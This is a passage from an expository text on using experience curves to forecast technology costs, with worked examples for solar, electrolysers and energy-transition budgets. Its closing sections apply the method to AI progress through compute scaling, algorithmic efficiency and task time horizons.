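Borrowing a learning rate from a poorly matched technology can distort a forecast. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier assessment by Schmidt and colleagues, who assumed that compressed air storage would have the same learning rate as pumped hydroelectric storage, a much older technology. Their projected cost for compressed air did not fall by 2030 and rose by 2% by 2050, while lithium-ion batteries became 86% cheaper. Such comparisons influence which technologies appear in national energy plans.

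Borrowing need not be all or nothing. A hierarchical (or Bayesian) model treats the true slopes of a group of technologies as draws from a common distribution, and pulls each estimate towards the group mean according to how noisy it is. If the group's true slopes have standard deviation s, then

pooled slope = w · own estimate + (1 − w) · group mean, where w = s²/(s² + SE²)

and SE is the standard error of the technology's own slope. Take a young energy technology with an estimated slope of −0.60, a learning rate of 34%, and a standard error of 0.20. Use the energy average of 16% as the group mean, a slope of −0.25, and assume that s is 0.15. Then

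w = 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.04) = 0.36

pooled slope = 0.36 · (−0.60) + 0.64 · (−0.25) = −0.376

Pooling gives a learning rate of 23% and reduces the uncertainty of the slope from 0.20 to 0.12. As data accumulate, the technology's own record gets more weight. If the standard error of the slope estimated from that record falls to 0.07, the weight w rises to 0.82 and the pooled learning rate to 31%.

The method's accuracy depends on how well the group represents the new technology. Technologies that improved are more likely to have published curves, so the group mean is probably too steep for a new technology whose success is uncertain. The spread s is also easy to overestimate, because the scatter of published slopes includes their estimation errors. If the observed variance is 0.0425 and the average squared standard error is 0.02, the true variance is only 0.0225. Using the larger figure would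 give noisy slopes too much weight.

Complete pooling gives every technology the same value. Farmer and Lafond did this for the carry-over of shocks and describe the choice as a trade-off between the bias of a shared value and the noise of individual estimates.

They also found a relation that helps with the spread. Across their 53 improving technologies, costs that fell faster also fluctuated more:

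volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 · yearly improvement

Volatility here is the standard deviation of yearly changes in log cost, and improvement is the average yearly fall in log cost. The fit has an R² of 0.87, with standard errors of 0.008 for the constant and 0.04 for the slope. Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

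The table compares the relation with the actual values. The last two technologies were not part of the fit.

| Technology | Yearly improvement | Volatility from the relation | Actual volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Sodium chlorate | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
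| US corn | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Onshore gas pipelines | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The relation between improvement rate and volatility is a useful guide for a young technology. With only three yearly changes, the 95% confidence interval for volatility runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it, whereas the relation's prediction is usually within a factor of two for technologies in the fit. A technology that improves by 0.20 a year should have a volatility of about 0.17. But an improvement rate estimated from three changes would have a standard error of about 0.10, which alone moves the predicted volatility by 0.08.

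The high R² also depends heavily on five very fast technologies, since none of the other 48 improved by more than about 0.12 a year. Keeping only technologies with a significant fall in cost also removed cases that improve slowly and fluctuate a lot, such as corn and gas pipelines, whose volatility is four to five times what the relation gives. A forecaster can't know in advance whether a new technology will be one of these cases.

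### Splitting the cost or adding a variable

Another response to an unstable slope is to look for stable slopes among the technology's components. A solar installation consists of modules, which factories produce for a world market, and wiring, labour and permits, whose costs fall more slowly. *A critical assessment of learning curves for solar and wind power technologies*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, warns against applying the module's rate to the whole system, now that modules make up a much smaller share of its cost.

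Suppose that modules make up half of a system's cost and get 23% cheaper with each doubling, while everything else gets 10% cheaper. After five doublings the system costs 43% of its original cost, compared with 27% if all of it had fallen at the module's rate. After ten doublings it costs 21%, compared with 7%. Fitting a separate curve to each component reproduces this slowdown without a change in any component's learning rate, and one of the components can be a raw material with no learning.

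They also require a cost record for each part, and often a separate measure of experience. Samadi gives the example of concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to produce heat. Its mirror field, heat storage and power block have different histories, so each would need its own cumulative total. A young technology seldom has even one good data series.

A second explanatory variable, usually the stock of R&D, addresses the worry that production gets credit for what laboratories did. The model becomes

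y = y0 + ωx + βk

where k is the log of the R&D stock. Samadi points out that such variables tend to move together with experience, and the cost in precision is easy to calculate. If r is the correlation between the two regressors, the standard error of ω grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), for a given residual spread. That is 2.3 at a correlation of 0.9, 3.2 at 0.95 and 7.1 at 0.99.

Adding R&D to an experience curve usually improves its fit to past data but may make its forecasts worse. As long as production and R&D keep growing in their old proportion, the single slope captures the effect of both, so leaving R&D out does not harm the forecast. Including it adds estimation error and requires the forecaster to predict future research spending. As a rule of thumb, an extra variable improves forecasts only if its true effect is larger than the standard error of its estimate. In the hindcasts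 of Nagy and colleagues, the extra variable did not improve the forecasts of Nordhaus's model, which combines time and experience. Including R&D becomes useful when the proportion changes, for example when a government cuts research but keeps subsidising sales. Short records rarely contain such a change, so they are usually not enough to estimate the separate effect of R&D.

### Whose experience counts

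All these remedies assume that the forecaster knows which production to count on the horizontal axis. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, show how much this choice matters for electrolysers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two dominant types are alkaline electrolysers, which use cheap materials such as nickel, and proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers, which need platinum and iridium. The core of an electrolyser is its stack, and Western and Chinese firms both make stacks of each type.

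Atouife and Jenkins compare three ways of pooling experience, all with a 20% learning rate. Under shared learning, every stack adds to one pool. Under technology-fragmented learning, alkaline and PEM stacks have separate pools. Under regional fragmentation, Western and Chinese makers of each type also learn separately, which gives four pools.

| Target for Western PEM stacks, starting from $600 per kilowatt | Shared learning | Fragmented learning |
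|---|---|---|
| Investment to reach $300 per kilowatt | about $60 billion | about $3 billion |
| Investment to reach $100 per kilowatt | more than $890 billion | about $41 billion |
| Capacity to reach $100 per kilowatt | 6,180 gigawatts | 287 gigawatts |

The gap arises because the shared pool already contains about 24 gigawatts, nearly all of it alkaline equipment in the chlorine industry, while PEM's own pool contains about one and so takes much less new capacity to double. If total capacity reached 100 gigawatts, divided equally among the four kinds of stack, the formula would put PEM stacks at about $380 per kilowatt with shared learning, still more expensive than Western alkaline stacks. With separate pools for the two types, PEM stacks would reach about $170 and become cheaper than the Western alkaline ones.

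Atouife and Jenkins hold the learning rate fixed while they change the pool, but a rate estimated on one pool doesn't generally apply to another, so we can't conclude from their results that fragmentation makes PEM cheap. By Sahal's identity, the fitted slope is the yearly change in log cost divided by the yearly growth in log experience. If PEM's own capacity had grown three times as fast as the total, the same price history that gives a slope of −0.32 on the total would give −0.11 on PEM alone. Halving the cost would then take a 640-fold increase in PEM capacity instead of a ninefold one. Atouife and Jenkins suggest that fragmentation may change the learning rate, but leave the question for later work. Until someone estimates a rate for each pool, their figures are best read as a measure of the forecast's sensitivity to how experience is pooled.

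Most of the cost of an electrolysis project lies outside the stack, in supporting equipment and in engineering and construction. Atouife and Jenkins assume a 10% learning rate for these costs and compare learning that stays within a region with learning that spreads worldwide. The two assumptions give U.S. costs in 2030 that differ by about $215 per kilowatt, or $0.41 per kilogram of hydrogen for a plant that runs half the time. In China the difference is negligible because these costs are already low. Including the uncertainty about stacks widens the U.S. gap to roughly $0.75 per kilogram, while hydrogen made from natural gas costs about $1 per kilogram.

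To bring these other costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt, the United States would have to install about 54 gigawatts if learning is local, or the world would have to install about 189 if learning is global. The BloombergNEF forecast that Atouife and Jenkins use is for 98 gigawatts worldwide in 2030, about half the global requirement, but only 10 in the United States, less than a fifth of the domestic requirement.

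## How do the slope and the spread become a forecast?

If future experience is known, the variance formula for the difference model gives a price forecast and an interval directly. Planners seldom know future experience, and they often need other quantities, such as the total cost of a programme or the chance that one technology becomes cheaper than another. In these cases, forecasters simulate many possible futures and count the outcomes.

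### Simulating many futures

One run of the simulation produces one possible cost path:

1. Draw a slope from a normal distribution centred on the estimate, with the standard error as its standard deviation. For solar modules these are −0.38 and about 0.08, including the allowance for shocks that carry over between years.
2. Draw a path of future experience, as a growth in log experience for each year.
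3. Draw a normal shock for each year and add ρ times the previous year's shock. For solar, the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.142, and ρ is 0.19.
4. Start from today's log cost. For each year in turn, add the slope times that year's growth, then add the shock. Take the antilog to get the cost.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, for example 10,000 times.
6. Sort the 10,000 costs for the year of interest. The middle one is the median forecast, and the 250th and 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

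Suppose the values drawn in one run are a slope of −0.45, growth in log experience of 0.25 a year for ten years, and shocks that add up to +0.30. Log cost then changes by −0.45 · 2.5 + 0.30 = −0.825, so the module costs 44% of today's price.

Each run has to keep the same slope throughout, because the slope is a single uncertain number. If a program draws a new slope every year, the errors partly cancel, and over ten years of steady growth the slope contributes only a tenth of the variance it should. With a short record, each run should also draw its own residual spread, which reproduces the wider Student's t interval. Using solar's figures, 10,000 runs give the ends of a ten-year interval to within about 2%, and 100 runs to within about 17%.

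### The solar forecast and prices since

Lafond and colleagues applied their method to solar modules using 41 years of prices, which contain 40 yearly changes. They assumed that experience would keep growing by exactly 0.318 a year. The median change in log price over ten years is then −0.380 · 0.318 · 10 = −1.21, so a module ends at about 0.30 of its starting price. The variance is

0.145² · 1.37 · (10 + 10²/40) = 0.36

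where 1.37 is the factor for carried-over shocks. The standard deviation is 0.60, and the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.97 of the starting price. The forecast gives about a 2% chance that modules end up dearer.

The record ended in the mid-2010s, so the ten-year forecast period is now over. Experience grew 13-fold in that time, compared with the 24-fold increase the forecast assumed. The world had about 230 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2015. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026), from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA-PVPS), gives 2,276 gigawatts for 2024 and another 698 installed in 2025. With the actual growth, the median forecast would have been 0.38 of the starting price, with an interval of 0.12 to 1.17.

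Modules sold for roughly $0.60 a watt in 2015 and $0.10 in 2025, about an eighth of the starting price after inflation. The price ended near the bottom of the interval, at about a third of the median forecast. Much of the gap opened late in the decade. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* describes a dramatic fall in module prices between 2022 and 2025, then stability into early 2026. Manufacturers were selling below cost during part of that fall, so the price probably overstates the technical progress. The price came close to falling outside the interval, but a single technology can't show whether the intervals are too narrow.

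The cost of solar electricity went the other way. Nagy and colleagues fitted a time trend to data up to 2009 and forecast that electricity from household systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11). The ranges show the typical size of an error and are not confidence limits. Interpolating between the two forecasts gives about 3.5 cents in 2025. They put the cost for large plants at about two-thirds of the household cost, which makes 2.3 cents, or perhaps 3.3 cents in 2025 dollars.

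The actual figure for new large plants in 2025 was 4.4 cents, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*, an article on the International Renewable Energy Agency's (IRENA) latest cost report. That is about a third above the forecast, well within the range, and 89% below the 2010 figure. To match the 2030 forecast, the cost would have to fall by more than half in five years, but IRENA expects slower progress up to 2035 than in the past decade.

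Modules therefore became cheaper faster than forecast, and solar electricity more slowly, partly because most of a plant's cost now lies outside the modules.

### When future experience is uncertain

If solar experience grew by 0.318 a year for another ten years, the world would have about 71,000 gigawatts of panels in 2035. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) gives 2,200 gigawatts of capacity and 1.9 petawatt-hours (PWh) of solar electricity for 2024. At that ratio, the panels of 2035 would produce about 62 PWh a year, twice the electricity the world generated in 2024, so the past growth rate is no longer a sensible default.

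Let Δx be the total growth in log experience up to the forecast date, now a random quantity. If it is independent of the slope and the shocks, the variance of log cost is

Var(shocks) + Var(ω̂)·E[Δx]² + ω²·Var(Δx) + Var(ω̂)·Var(Δx)

The first two terms are the same as in the earlier formula, but with expected growth in place of known growth. The third is the uncertainty in experience, converted into log cost by the slope. The fourth, which is usually tiny, reflects that an error in the slope matters more when experience grows by more than expected.

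Over a few years, the shocks are nearly always the largest source of forecast error. The second term is larger than the third when the percentage error in the slope is larger than the percentage error in Δx. Solar's slope is uncertain by about 20%, so for solar the third term is larger if the forecaster's uncertainty about Δx exceeds 20%.

How fast the third term grows with the horizon depends on the kind of uncertainty. If growth fluctuates independently from year to year around a known average, Var(Δx) increases in proportion to the horizon, as the variance from the shocks does. If the average itself is unknown, Var(Δx) increases with the square of the horizon, so the third term eventually exceeds the shock term. With solar's slope and spread, the two terms are equal after ten years if the uncertainty in average growth is 0.14 a year, and after twenty years if it is 0.10.

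### Forecasting how much solar the world will build

To fill in Δx, a forecaster needs a distribution for deployment. Wagenvoort and colleagues derive one from the growth of 120 mature technologies, ranging from canals to mobile phones. New technologies tend to grow along an S-curve, which is nearly exponential at first and flattens as the market fills. The researchers model the yearly growth rate as

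k · [1 − (Y/L)^(2/3)]

where Y is the current level, L the final ceiling and k the initial growth rate. At 5% of the ceiling, a technology still grows at 86% of its initial rate, and at half the ceiling it grows at 37%. The exponent 2/3 is the same for every technology, while k and L differ. The method starts from distributions based on the 120 histories and updates them with the technology's own record.

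In backtests, the median forecast was typically within a factor of two of the actual level, even when the technology had reached only 5% of its ceiling. The intervals were somewhat too narrow at the upper end, so the researchers widened them. The backtests leave out technologies that failed, because every technology in the set had reached at least 80% of its estimated ceiling.

Their median for solar in 2050 is 85 PWh a year, about as much as all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% interval is wide, at 18 to 290 PWh, because solar's growth is still almost indistinguishable from an exponential, which makes its ceiling hard to estimate. Wagenvoort's thesis estimates that solar has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its ceiling, while wind, whose growth is already slowing, has reached between 12% and 63%. An earlier version of the 2050 forecast in the thesis has a median of 80 PWh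 and an interval of 13 to 470, so the upper end depends heavily on details of the method.

If experience grows in proportion to solar generation, the later forecast implies a Δx of about 3.8 between 2024 and 2050, with a standard deviation of about 0.85. The median module price in 2050 is then 24% of the 2024 price, and the variance of log price splits up as follows:

| Source of uncertainty | Variance | Share |
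|---|---|---|
| Future shocks | 0.75 | 79% |
| Slope | 0.09 | 9% |
| Future experience | 0.10 | 11% |
| Slope and experience together | 0.004 | under 1% |

The range for deployment spans a factor of 16 but adds only about a tenth to the forecast's variance. With a slope of −0.38, a 16-fold difference in experience changes the price by less than a factor of three, while 26 years of shocks can easily change it by more. For a technology with solar's slope but a residual spread as small as sodium chlorate's, the experience term would instead be about twice the shock term.

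The calculation assumes that shocks to cost don't affect deployment. But a lucky fall in price probably increases sales, which lowers the price further. If the correlation between shocks and Δx were −0.5, the total variance would be 29% larger and the interval on the log scale about 14% wider. A simulation can include this feedback by making each year's sales depend on the price so far, but it then needs an estimate of how buyers respond.

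Another method projects much less solar deployment. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, expect solar to supply 20.8% of the world's electricity in 2050, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 9.8% to 46.5%. If electricity generation doubles by then, their median is about 13 PWh and their 95th percentile about 29 PWh, both far below Wagenvoort and colleagues' median of 85 PWh.

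The two teams use different historical data. Jakhmola and colleagues use the growth of solar and wind in individual countries, where policy changes cause spurts and slowdowns. The same team's *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) finds that growth typically stops accelerating when a technology supplies about 3% of a country's electricity, and then becomes steady and roughly linear. They fitted their model to data up to 2015 and projected a 4.8% share for solar in 2023, when the actual share was 5.3%. An exponential curve gave 12%, and a logistic S-curve, the most common kind, gave 1.5%.

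That is a good result over eight years, but it is weaker evidence about the next 25, when batteries could remove some of the barriers that slowed the early adopters. The disagreement also affects the price forecast. With 13 PWh in 2050, the median module price would be about 48% of the 2024 price instead of 24%.

### The cost of replacing fossil fuels

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applies the simulation to the whole energy system. It uses the experience curve, with ρ = 0.19, for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers. Oil, coal and gas prices are about the same after inflation as they were 140 years ago, so it models them as fluctuating but returning to a long-run average. With power plants, grids and long-duration batteries added, the model covers about 90% of the energy used today.

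Three scenarios run from 2021 to 2070 and supply the same energy services, which grow by 2% a year:

- In the Fast Transition, solar, wind and batteries keep growing a little below their long-term rates for about a decade, and fossil fuels disappear by around 2050.
- In the Slow Transition, growth slows down immediately and fossil fuels last until around 2070.
- In No Transition, the energy system stays much as it is for decades.

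For each scenario, the researchers simulated many cost paths, added up the spending and discounted it to the present. The Fast Transition is cheaper than No Transition by about $12 trillion on average at a discount rate of 1.4%, and by about $5 trillion at 5%. It has roughly an 80% chance of being cheaper at any reasonable discount rate. These figures leave out the damage from climate change. In 2050, electricity grids cost about $140 billion a year more under the Fast Transition, but the whole system costs about $5.9 trillion a year, compared with $6.3 trillion under No Transition. The Slow Transition saves less because the world pays for fossil fuels for longer.

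The most obvious objection is that the researchers chose the deployment paths. The 80% chance of a saving assumes that the world carries out the Fast Transition. Way and colleagues say so, and argue that the path is plausible because it follows past trends. Later deployment forecasts are less encouraging. In Wagenvoort's thesis, the median year for net-zero emissions is 2068, with a 10% chance of reaching it before 2050, which is closer to the Slow Transition. Jakhmola and colleagues' median for solar is far lower than Wagenvoort's, and their higher median for wind makes up only a small part of the difference. Neither forecast contradicts the estimated saving, but both suggest that achieving it would take much stronger policy than in the past.

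Another objection is that, in the experience curve, production accounts for the whole fall in cost. The researchers repeated the analysis with a time trend, in which building more has no effect on cost, and reached similar conclusions. With the time trend, costs keep falling after growth slows, and the Fast Transition saves even more.

Whether to assume a cost floor is harder to settle. Most large energy models include a floor for solar costs, but Way and colleagues assume none, noting that solar has already broken through many such floors. They also collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. This is strong evidence against the old floors, but it doesn't show that no floor exists. The cost of solar electricity did not fall in 2025. One flat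 year means little, but several in a row would be a reason to model a solar plant's components separately.

Some simplifications make the Fast Transition look more expensive. If a green technology turned out to be expensive, planners would switch to something else, but the model assumes they keep buying it. The researchers also left out cheap options such as heat pumps and shifting demand to sunny hours, for lack of data. But they held the unit cost of grids constant, which could be optimistic if cables and permits become scarcer as every country builds at once.

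### The chance that one technology undercuts another

To find the chance that technology A will be cheaper than technology B, simulate both and count the runs in which A's cost is lower. When both costs are lognormal, a formula gives the same answer. If d is the forecast gap in log cost (A minus B) and V is the variance of that gap, then

probability that A is cheaper = Φ(−d/√V)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two sets of shocks are independent, V is the sum of the two forecast variances.

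In 2025 solar electricity cost $44 per megawatt-hour on average and onshore wind $33, a gap of 0.29 in log cost. Since 2010 solar's cost has fallen by 89% and wind's by 71%, or about 0.147 and 0.083 a year in log terms. The table uses these trends and a record of 15 years. It uses the residual spreads of solar modules and wind turbines, 0.145 and 0.050, in place of those of the electricity costs.

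| Pace of both trends | Chance that solar is cheaper in 5 years | Chance that solar is cheaper in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2010–2025 | 53% | 69% |
| Half as fast | 39% | 52% |

At half the past pace, the median forecasts still have wind cheaper than solar in 2030, but solar has nearly a two-in-five chance of being cheaper. A planner who looked only at the medians would miss that chance. Shocks that hit both technologies, such as a rise in interest rates, narrow the distribution of the gap between their costs and push the probabilities away from 50%.

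The chance that solar becomes cheaper than wind at some point before 2030 is higher than the chance that it is cheaper in 2030, because in some runs solar becomes cheaper and then more expensive again. A forecaster who cares about when solar first becomes cheaper, perhaps because a contract allows only one switch, has to check every year of each run.

IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025) reports that solar was already 41% cheaper on average in 2024 than the lowest-cost fossil alternative.

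### The money needed to reach a target price

Let c0 be today's price, Z0 today's experience and c* the target. Rearranging the experience curve gives the experience Z* at which the price reaches the target:

Z*/Z0 = (c*/c0)^(1/ω)

The spending along the way is the area under the curve between Z0 and Z*:

spending = c0 · Z0 · [(Z*/Z0)^(1+ω) − 1] / (1 + ω)

Suppose a group of governments wants module prices to fall from $0.10 to $0.05 a watt. Manufacturers had shipped about 3,178 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The table shows the estimated slope and two others, one about two standard errors below it and one about two above (the standard error is 0.067).

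| Slope | Learning rate | Required growth in total shipments | Total spending | Part of spending above $0.05 a watt | Years at 700 gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.51 | 30% | 3.9-fold | $0.6 trillion | $0.15 trillion | 13 |
| −0.38 | 23% | 6.2-fold | $1.1 trillion | $0.25 trillion | 24 |
| −0.25 | 16% | 16-fold | $3.0 trillion | $0.58 trillion | 68 |

Most of the spending buys panels that people would want anyway, so the next-to-last column is a better measure of what the target costs. Those figures still vary almost fourfold, and their range is lopsided because the slope is in the exponent's denominator. The same sensitivity to the slope caused Alberth's tenfold errors in break-even forecasts.

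The table leaves out the shocks. At 700 gigawatts a year, the middle slope takes 24 years to halve the price, but the simulation gives about a one-in-three chance that the price will be below $0.05 after ten years. Favorable shocks can lower the price without the projected spending, while a run of bad ones can leave it above the target after the whole budget is spent. I would therefore report the probability of reaching the target for each of several budgets instead of a single break-even sum.

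A budget in dollars also buys an uncertain number of panels. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that investment in solar fell by 11.5% in 2025 while newly installed capacity rose by more than 15%. Each dollar therefore bought about 30% more capacity than in 2024.

### Dividing money between technologies

In ordinary portfolio theory, which the economist Harry Markowitz developed in the 1950s, an investor weighs the expected return of a mix of assets against its variance. Spreading money over independent assets reduces the risk, and one small investor's purchases don't change the returns. But when a technology follows an experience curve, buying more of it makes it cheaper. *Wright meets Markowitz* analyzes how to divide money between two such technologies. Concentrating the money on one speeds up learning but raises the risk of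 backing the wrong one. The problem can have several local optima, so a planner who improves a mix by small steps may settle on a poor one.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose two new technologies each cost $1 a unit, have one unit of experience and follow a slope of −0.38. A buyer needs two units now and eight later. In each period, each technology's log cost receives an independent shock with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the price reflects the units bought in that period.

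| Strategy | Expected total cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Buy only one technology | $5.05 | $2.32 |
| Split both purchases equally | $6.22 | $2.04 |
| Buy one unit of each, then eight of the cheaper | $4.67 | $1.70 |

An equal split costs 23% more than picking one technology, because neither moves far along its curve, and it reduces the risk only a little. Trying both and then committing to one costs less and reduces the risk more. The early purchases show which technology has had the more favorable shocks, and that advantage lasts because shocks are permanent in the difference model. In the level model shocks are temporary, so the price after the first purchase would help little in choosing between the technologies.

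Splitting purchases makes more sense when the technologies are mature. If each starts with 100 units of experience, ten more units hardly change the price, and splitting both purchases equally raises the expected cost by only 1.5% while cutting the standard deviation by 28%. The case for concentration also weakens if production causes only part of the fall in cost, because each purchase then lowers future costs by less than the fitted slope implies. Splitting helps less when the same shocks affect both technologies. For example, buying two kinds of solar cell made from the same silicon gives little protection against a silicon shortage.

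## What happens when the method is applied to AI progress?

AI has no settled unit of output to count, because a new language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) can do things that earlier models couldn't. So researchers use substitutes on both axes of the experience curve.

People who apply experience curves to AI most often measure experience by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Other candidates are cumulative research spending and the number of tokens (word fragments) that models have processed for users. Performance can mean a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the length of the tasks a model can complete, or the price per token at a given level of ability.

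The closest match to Wright's pairing is price per token against total tokens served. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, suggests this pairing but knows of no definitive public data for it. Without token totals, price data can only be used to fit a trend over time.

Another commenter there describes a small experience curve in the strict sense. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, training speed has followed a power law in the number of tries, rising about 25-fold over 58 records in under two years. If the line runs through the first record, training time falls by about 42% each time the number of records doubles.

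### One model's scaling law and an industry's curve

A scaling law relates a model's performance to the compute used to train it, with the algorithm and data recipe held fixed. A developer can measure one by training the same design at several sizes within a few weeks, so the passage of time can't explain the result. Each point is a single training run, and compute is counted separately for each run, not cumulatively.

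The AI industry's experience curve is steeper than the scaling laws of individual designs because each year's best model has used both more compute and a better algorithm. A forecaster who applies a scaling law's slope to the whole industry therefore leaves out the effect of better algorithms, and one who uses the industry's slope to predict how much a larger run of the same design will improve overestimates the gain.

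### Capability against training compute

Benchmarks wear out quickly, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α says how sharply the score responds to the gap between them. A model scores 50% when C equals D. On this scale GPT-4, released by the AI company OpenAI in 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, from 2025, has 2.65.

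The scale is already logarithmic, like a chess rating, because the odds of a correct answer are e^(α(C − D)). The researchers could therefore use the semi-log form:

C = k · log F + b

F is training compute, k is the slope of the scaling law, and b measures the quality of the algorithm. Compute and algorithms improved together, so a regression on all the models at once would have trouble separating them. Ho and colleagues instead estimated k within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four sizes trained on one recipe. They got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and took the average, 0.168. With k fixed, b follows for every other model, and among the leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

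e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

At k = 0.168, compute alone would have had to grow about 500-fold to cover the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The factor of 6 is very uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50, mostly because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The slope from LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a factor of 20, and the slope from LLaMA 2 gives 4. Using the average slope for every model is complete pooling, and that average comes from only three model families.

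Total capability at the frontier grew by 0.55 a year. Subtracting the 0.297 leaves 0.253 for compute, which implies that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, close to direct estimates. At that rate, the historical slope is about 0.37 per unit of log compute, more than twice the slope of the scaling law.

Extending the trend of 0.55 a year gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Ho and colleagues convert this into a task length with a second fitted line and get 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is 11.5 times the bottom. The uncertainty in the yearly rate, 0.45 to 0.67, produces a factor of 11.4 over three years even without future shocks. The published range therefore looks like a confidence interval for the trend, and a prediction interval would be wider because it would include those shocks.

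### Better algorithms may need more compute

In this formula, the yearly gain in b does not depend on how much compute developers use. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues question that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks with and without the main inventions of that period, and all the changes they tested together made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

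They then trained networks of several sizes using both the older LSTM design and the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a 29th to reach a harder one.

A little algebra shows how this can look like steady invention. Suppose that error above its lowest possible value falls as F^(−p) for the old design and as F^(−q) for the new one, with q larger than p. Setting the two errors equal gives the efficiency gain of the new design:

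gain ∝ F^(1 − p/q)

Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. If the gain from switching to a new algorithm rises as a power of compute, it therefore grows by a constant percentage each year, even if nobody invents anything after the switch. Gundlach and colleagues find that the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.35. The same series of models has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer.

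Extrapolating to 2023 budgets gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers, 3.7-fold from a better division of compute between model size and data, and 2.6-fold from everything else, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The benefits of the first two innovations depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in log terms. By this estimate, compute drove most of the progress that earlier work had attributed to the passage of time.

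The study extrapolates a long way, from experiments on Transformers with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 2023 budgets of around 10^22 operations. The two innovations still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller. But the estimate is lower than the earlier one by a factor of 6.5, and the study leaves out everything after 2023, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It makes a good case that compute and algorithms can't be forecast separately, but a weaker one for the exact share of the gain due to the two innovations.

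### Task length when compute slows down

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly.

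In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency A of the algorithms. Researchers improve A by running experiments, with E standing for experimental compute:

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run

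growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

The ratio λ/β is the return to research effort, and an estimate for OpenAI puts it at about 0.95. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where γ is the slope of log horizon on log training compute for a fixed algorithm. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, from models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Together the two estimates give 0.454 · 1.95 ≈ 0.89, so a doubling of compute would lengthen the horizon by about 85%. For the forecast they use OpenAI's own history, in which compute and horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the two routes agree fairly well.

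If AI systems did the research themselves, and their effort grew in proportion to A, the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth would then speed up without any extra compute if the returns to research, λ/β, were above 1, and slow down if they were below 1. An estimate of 0.95 is too close to 1 to show which would happen. Whitfill and colleagues rule out this feedback by assuming that compute, not labour, limits research.

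They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This moves the forecast for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and delays the same milestone at 80% reliability by seven years. Because the slowdown starts in about 2028, data through late 2026 can't test these delays.

Their data also fit a slight curve, in which each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon a little less. Using this curve raises the R² of the scaling fit from 0.949 to 0.972, a difference hardly visible on a chart, but it increases the delay before a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

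### Should the horizontal axis be time or input?

METR extrapolated its trend by calendar date, while the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses effective compute. This model converts the past trend of horizon by date into a trend of horizon by effective compute, extends it to the horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers, and calculates when effective compute will reach that level. The two main reasons given for this approach are that compute and the number of researchers won't keep growing at their past rates, and that AI systems that speed up research would push the trend upwards.

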